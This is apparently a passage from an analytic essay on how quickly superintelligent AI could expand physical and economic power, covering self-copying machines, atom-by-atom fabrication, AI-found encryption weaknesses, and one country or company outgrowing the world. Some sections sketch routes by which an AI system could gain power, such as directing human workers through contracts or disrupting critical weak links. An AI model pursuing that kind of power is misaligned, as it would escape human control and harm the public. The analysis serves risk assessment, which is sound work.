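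They also checked whether manufacturers could gain enough experience to reach that speed before the Earth ran out of room. A twentieth of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots that each used as much energy as a human body, which is a billion times the number of humanoid robots built by 2025. In their middle estimate, each thousandfold increase in production makes doubling ten times faster, so a billionfold increase would cut a doubling time of one year to a few hours.

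The result depends heavily on the starting point. Humanoid robots are rare, but they depend on mines, power stations and factories, which are common. The same amount of sunlight is only about 560 times the world's present energy use. If industry as a whole grew by that factor and learned at the same rate, its doubling time would fall from a year to about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar warn that slower progress in factories and infrastructure could hold the robots back.

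### What living things prove

Some bacteria copy themselves in minutes, at ordinary temperatures, out of common elements, so physics allows self-copying this fast. A single *E. coli* that kept doubling every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Food supply usually limits bacteria much more than copying speed does.

But the fastest organisms start with ingredients that other organisms have made. *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes in a rich broth, and fruit flies eat yeast and fruit. These organisms are like a factory that receives finished components, whereas Binder's estimates for industry start from ore. Algae are a fairer comparison because they live on light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. A doubling time of two hours is still very fast.

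A bigger difference, as Binder points out, is that algae cannot generate electricity, hold a large structure together or move energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy. Epoch AI calls the comparison with fruit flies weak evidence because nobody knows whether it applies to machines that AI would build.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the small machines could multiply first and then switch to building larger ones, by instinct or on instructions from an AI. If this worked, one kilogram of machines that doubled every two days would grow to more than a billion tonnes in 80 days. But they acknowledge that nobody can program a fruit fly like a computer, and making an organism that could build a motor on command would require a far better understanding of biology than anyone has now.

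### Energy for copying

Very small machines would still need energy to copy themselves. Suppose a kilogram of machinery takes at least 20 megajoules to make, which is between the chemical minimums for plastic and aluminium. If it copies itself once a day, it needs about 230 watts, roughly the output of six square metres of Binder's solar film. Copying itself every hour would take 5.6 kilowatts.

One kilogram of machines that copied themselves daily would grow to about 78 million tonnes in just over five weeks. Copying would then use as much energy as the whole world does now, although the machines would weigh only about 4 percent as much as the steel made each year. After that, they could multiply only as fast as their power supply grew.

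The machines could collect their own sunlight. Binder's film takes about 28 hours to produce the energy used to make it, but would take only about nine if it were made with the minimum energy the chemistry requires. A thinner film would take less time, but it has to be at least a few hundred nanometres thick to absorb the light. Growth would stop being exponential once the copies ran out of bare ground and began to shade one another.

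Binder concludes that nanotechnology would not help much if an economy still had to store power overnight and send it across a country, because the same limits on batteries and wires would apply. The economy's energy supply would still take weeks to double. If the machines did all their work where they collected sunlight, he could not rule out a doubling time of several days.

### Drexler and Smalley

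K. Eric Drexler made molecular nanotechnology famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed molecular assemblers, devices that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where a designer wanted. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said in 2001 that such devices were impossible. He argued that an assembler's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit around the atoms they had to control and too sticky to let go of them.

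Drexler and Smalley argued the matter in four letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and didn't need them. When two molecules meet, the atoms in each are already bonded to their neighbours, so the machine has to position only the molecules. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells, also work without fingers.

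In response to the comparison with enzymes, Smalley wrote that enzymes need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel, copper, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. He wrote that an assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that people had failed to discover for centuries.

Drexler answered that he had in mind a factory with conveyors and mechanical arms, not a cell with enzymes or a swarm of roaming robots. He said that holding molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions, and that each arm could perform about a million reactions a second. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

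Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water, as chemists had known since the 1980s that many enzymes work in nearly dry solvents. His doubt about the number of usable reactions was much better founded. Drexler had calculations but no working example, and only experiments could show how many reactions would work.

### Placing atoms in 2026

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which they placed carbon atoms on silicon one pair at a time. They work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and their co-authors include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, longtime advocates of Drexler's approach.

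The team stands cage-shaped molecules on a silicon surface. Each molecule has three legs and, on top, a pair of carbon atoms covered by a protective iodine atom. A voltage removes the iodine and exposes the reactive carbon. The team then switches the voltage off and brings a flat silicon chip closer in steps smaller than an atom, until the carbon bonds to a prepared spot on the chip. When they pull the chip away, the carbon pair stays on it. They do all this in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

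The largest pattern, an X, has nine pairs, or 18 atoms. The researchers also built an eight-atom pattern in which two of the pairs extended pairs already in place. Its four steps succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time, so all four would succeed about 70 percent of the time.

In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of molecule on bare silicon. It added carbon in 107 of 197 attempts, and the main unwanted result was pulling out a silicon atom instead. They then designed a tool to remove silicon, with shorter legs and one germanium atom replaced by carbon. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and they used it to carve structures by taking out about ten atoms.

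These results contradict Smalley's claim that simple mechanical motion could not produce precise chemistry. But the list of reactions is still very short, and the tools can't make more tools. Chemists make the tool molecules in the ordinary way, and the team uses a new one for each carbon pair.

Current techniques are very far from being able to build a self-copying machine. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites a design by Merkle and Freitas for one of the smallest possible assemblers, which would weigh as much as about 200 million carbon atoms. At 93 percent reliability, even 100 steps in a row would succeed only about once in 1,400 attempts. Placing 100 million pairs of atoms with an even chance of no mistakes would require an error rate of about seven in a billion. Machines that corrected errors could tolerate a higher rate, and Blue and colleagues have demonstrated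 a simple form of correction by picking up a stray silicon atom. Speed is also a problem, since at one pair an hour the assembler would take more than 11,000 years to build. At Drexler's figure of a million pairs a second, it would take under two minutes.

Other groups are working on related problems. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that can move individual molecules. Popa's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (2026) reports that Atomic Machines has raised $250 million to build tiny machines directly from code. The company's parts are measured in micrometres, however, and are thousands of atoms across. DNA origami, which folds DNA strands into chosen shapes, is closer to the route Drexler recommended in 2003, which starts with molecules that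 assemble themselves in liquid. Dam's *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (2026) reports that poor stability and difficulties with large-scale manufacturing still limit the technique's use.

### Engineering ahead of its time

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed estimating how long AI would need to develop particular technologies. A researcher would define the technology precisely and state how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, then estimate the time or resources they would need. If a billion AI systems as good as human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems could not, a superintelligence still might, but the estimate would at least show what it had to do better.

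Epoch AI points to earlier engineers who correctly worked out what nobody could yet build. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed which fuels could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. His equation implies that

launch mass / final mass = e^(speed gained / exhaust speed).

Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second, ignoring air resistance and other losses. Gunpowder exhaust leaves at roughly one kilometre a second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 73,000 tonnes for each tonne that escaped. With hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust leaves at about 4.4 kilometres a second, 13 tonnes would be enough. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communication satellites about 19 years early.

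Armstrong and Sandberg used the same approach to study self-copying space probes. Their upper limit was a 1980 design by Freitas, whose copying machinery weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to make a copy. Because a one-gram acorn can build an oak, they assumed that 30 grams of machinery would eventually be enough. They calculated that launching fusion-powered probes of this kind to every reachable galaxy would take six hours of the Sun's energy output. With the 500-tonne machinery, it would take 11,400 years of that output. The energy would come from solar collectors made by dismantling Mercury. In their model, the dismantling takes 31 years, and each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors.

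They admit that showing a machine is compatible with physics is much easier than showing that anyone could plausibly build it. They also assume that people will have self-copying machines within the next few millennia, so their paper is not evidence that a superintelligence could make one in a year or two.

Epoch AI concedes that it chose successful examples. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s, but this has not happened. Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated what was possible, but no one could have used his calculation to predict how many engines would explode before one worked.

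### Experiments before the first replicator

In 2008, Freitas and Merkle offered a starting point for a molecular assembler. They calculated that nine kinds of tool and 65 reaction sequences would be enough to build diamond structures, including more of the same tools. Showing that one sequence fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million trials without a failure, or almost 200 million for all 65 sequences. A thousand automated microscopes, each running one trial a minute, would finish all the trials in about four and a half months, but nobody has microscopes that fast yet.

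As with other experiments, the number of redesigns that must be done in sequence matters more. Blue and colleagues correctly predicted that a stronger bond in their tool would favour removing silicon, so one redesign was enough. If a superintelligence usually predicted that well, it might need 20 rounds of designing, making and testing tools, which would take less than two years at a month each. If the tools kept behaving unexpectedly and it needed 200 rounds, the work would take almost 17 years. No good evidence yet favours either number. A complete assembler would also need motors, controls and a supply of clean molecules.

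An engineered microbe would start with a large advantage, because cells already copy themselves. Even so, small errors can be hard to find. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium that ran on a chemically built genome of about a million letters. An earlier version could not live because of one wrong letter in an essential gene, which delayed the work by about three months. In 2016 they made a simpler cell with only 473 genes, and did not know what 149 of them did. A superintelligence would have to do experiments to find out, but it could get many results overnight with a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes.

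## What a physically limited system could still do

Even if robot factories and self-copying machines took decades to arrive, a superintelligence could have large effects through things people have already built, so slow physical progress would not guarantee safety. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links, the essential tasks that hold down total output, slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms. Improving one of these tasks adds little while the others stay weak, but disrupting one can stop everything that depends on it. He gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

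### Breaking one link

The production function from the earlier discussion of weak links gives an idea of how lopsided this is. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and the productivity of one of them is multiplied by x. Total output is then multiplied by

(0.99 + 0.01·x^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ.

| Change in one task out of 100 | Output if σ is 0.5 | Output if σ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
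| It becomes infinitely productive | up 1% | up 0.4% |
| It falls to a tenth | down 8% | down 39% |
| It falls to a hundredth | down 50% | down 93% |

The formula leaves out stockpiles and spare capacity, which reduce the harm from a short interruption, and repairs, which end it. But firms can hardly change how they work within a few days, so the elasticity during a sudden failure is probably lower than the one economists measure over years.

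In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty software update and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, fewer than 1 percent of the world's total. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because staff had to restart many of the machines by hand. Most businesses were working again within days, but nobody was trying to stop them. Recovery would be much harder if an attacker kept finding new weaknesses.

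### Software and networks that already exist

Many activities depend on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects online banking, private messages and hospital records. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number.

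In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack old 1024-bit RSA keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, so this mainly affected old equipment.

A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say that the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and that they do not affect the American government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the findings are, because the government has not said which encryption is affected. Two days before the announcement, experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark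 confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) points out that a computer can check immediately whether an attack works, so discovering attacks can be very fast. Defence is often slower because somebody has to update or replace the equipment, and this physical delay helps the attacker. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities want to finish moving to post-quantum encryption by the start of 2031. According to DiMolfetta's *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

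The NSA also says that America's adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. New encryption can't protect copies they already have. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Information is at risk if

years it must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until someone can break it.

A hospital might have to keep records secret for 20 years and need four years to change its systems. The records it sends just before the change would then be at risk if anyone could break the old encryption within 24 years.

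The same skills also help defenders. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and drafted patches for them. Patches are easy to copy, so defence can be quick on computers that update automatically. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to find an unknown flaw in a popular program and write code to exploit it, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). The attempt failed, and Google told the program's makers about the flaw. Whether a superintelligence would help attackers or defenders more therefore depends a good deal on who has it first and how quickly everyone else installs the patches.

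### People, firms and knowledge that already exist

A superintelligence could also work through people. Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year, but other companies' factories assemble nearly all of them. An AI system with money and permission to sign contracts could direct production in much the same way. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes American superintelligent systems telling German workers how to build robots using Germany's existing factories and machines.

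Better direction increases the output of existing factories, but only up to their capacity. People can also refuse the work, or ask what the parts are for. A reader of Davidson and MacAskill's interview adds that an AI could calculate how much wood a table needs more easily than it could learn what would persuade a particular person to make one. This is a fair objection to replacing markets altogether, but it matters less if an AI can offer a wage and see who accepts.

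Some useful discoveries need no new production because they rely on existing knowledge and materials. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers painfully cold, while another group reported that fish oil had the opposite effects. Hardly anyone had read both groups of papers. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later supported the idea. A superintelligence could read every paper in medicine and look for such connections.

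New uses for existing materials can have large effects. In June 2020 a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals had used for decades, cut deaths among COVID patients on ventilators by about a third. British hospitals could adopt the treatment the same day because they already had the drug. Collecting the evidence still took about three months and required more than 6,000 patients. The process was fast mainly because nobody had to develop or manufacture a new drug. Harmful uses can also rely on existing materials. A virology laboratory, for instance, already holds the dangerous material that makes Jones's example worrying.

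### Growing faster than a rival

A slower way to gain power is to outgrow everyone else. In the earlier example of two economies that start equal, one country reinvests everything and grows at 0.8 a year, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. After t years, the first economy is e^((0.8 − 0.4)·t) times the size of the second.

| Years | Faster economy, compared with its start | Slower economy, compared with its start | Ratio |
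|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 |
| 5 | 55 times | 7.4 times | 7.4 |

The slower country falls behind within two years, even though it is growing far faster than any large economy ever has. At ordinary growth rates of 2.5 and 1.5 percent a year, the ratio of the two economies' sizes would take 69 years to double.

A head start has a similar effect. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a country that begins two years earlier has four times the production. If both then grow at the same constant rate, the gap stays at four to one. Forethought argues that it could widen instead, because growth might accelerate as an economy gets bigger. In its simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to output, so

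Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − k·Y₀·t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, and k is 0.005. Their initial growth rates are 0.3 and 0.2 a year. After three years the larger country produces 600 units and the smaller one 100, so a lead of 1.5 to one has become six to one.

Trade makes this much harder for a single country. If the others trade with one another, the country has to be measured against their combined economy, and the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. Forethought thinks AI could raise that share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. But no country makes everything it needs, and Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut a country's output to a third of its previous level. If output then doubled every year, recovery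 would take about 19 months. A government that cared enough about dominance might accept the loss.

A more serious objection, which Forethought itself finds fairly convincing, is that other countries could copy the leading country's technology. A country that is behind can adopt inventions without repeating the research, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, so many of the new robots would be built and used abroad. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

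In a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader argues that leaks and spying would become much rarer once AI systems, rather than people, held the important secrets. The reader thinks even a small nation with a sufficient head start could outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Those are big exceptions, because governments that could see themselves becoming irrelevant in a few years would have strong reasons to attack or impose an embargo. The paper deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis.

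The political scientist Ding (2021) argues that historical shifts in power between great nations have depended more on how widely each spread new general-purpose technologies through its economy than on which one dominated the newest industries. If he is right, the country that builds the first superintelligence need not be the one growing at 0.8. But whichever country is growing at 0.4 would still fall behind.

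Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company that began with $1 trillion of physical capital would need nearly nine doublings to pass the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else has. With monthly doublings, this would take about nine months. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, it would take almost nine years even if no one else grew, which would give governments plenty of time to step in.

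### What an economic lead means in a war

Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, which would be enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output, so an economy one doubling ahead might look 30 years more advanced. But those past doublings came largely from better technology, while Binder's robot economy can double in a year by building more of the same factories. That could give it twice as many of today's tanks, but not the more advanced tanks of 2056. The comparison works only if weapons research speeds up as much as production, and weapons also need physical tests.

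Sheer quantity would still matter. In the example above, the faster country produces 2.2 times as much after two years. If both countries had spent the same share of output on weapons, it would have built about 1.6 times as many over the whole period, because most of its advantage is recent. The engineer Frederick Lanchester showed in 1916 what such a lead could mean. If every weapon can fire at the enemy and all are equally good, each side loses weapons in proportion to the number it faces:

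dA/dt = −c·B and dB/dt = −c·A, so A² − B² stays constant.

A force with 1.6 times as many weapons as its opponent could wipe out the smaller force and lose only about a fifth of its own. Real battles are much messier, but the result explains why a moderate industrial lead could frighten a rival.

Nuclear weapons weaken the argument considerably. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous. To dominate a nuclear power, a country would need a reliable way to prevent retaliation, which more tanks or drones would not necessarily provide. A long technological lead might, so the dispute over the 30 years matters more than the ratio of GDPs.

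Growth could also shift power inside a country. Binder notes that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over their rulers. If machines did the work and the fighting, a government could ignore its people more easily, as some rulers of oil-rich countries already do. This could happen even if every country grew at the same rate and none attacked another.

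A country might make a temporary lead permanent by expanding into space. Forethought points out that a country that claimed most of the Sun's energy could stay ahead even after its rivals had copied all its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of the world's output could take much more than 60 percent of the solar system, since other countries would have good reason to object.

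### Time to respond

Physical growth gives some warning. If automated factories make up 1 percent of world industry and double every year, they would match all of today's industry in about 6.6 years. If they double every 16 days, they would take about 15 weeks, which is less time than legislatures usually take to pass a law. Princeton (2026), summarizing a seminar by Jones and Tonetti, suggests that a 75-year delay before explosive growth might let humanity deal with inequality, politics and the existential risks of AI. That would be ample time for problems caused by growth, but attacks on software could come decades earlier.

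Testing AI before its release can give some warning of those too. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had worked for about 60 hours and found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that experts had reviewed for two years. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme before anyone had to remove it from millions of devices. After their more recent discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

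Other organisations can prepare without knowing which encryption method will fail next. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes readiness as the ability to change algorithms quickly, rather than confidence in any one of them. They also need to know how urgent the change is. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises the American government for withholding details and argues that it should brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly. Secrecy may keep attackers from learning where to look, but it also makes it harder for a hospital with a limited budget to decide which systems to replace first.

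The early weeks of the COVID pandemic show how differently two governments can use the same warning. South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case around 20 January 2020. A week later, South Korean officials met with test makers and promised quick approval, and they approved the first company's test on 4 February. American officials relied on a government test that turned out to be faulty, and did not let most other laboratories use their own until the end of February. By mid-March, South Korea had run about five times as many tests as the United States, which has more than six times as many people.
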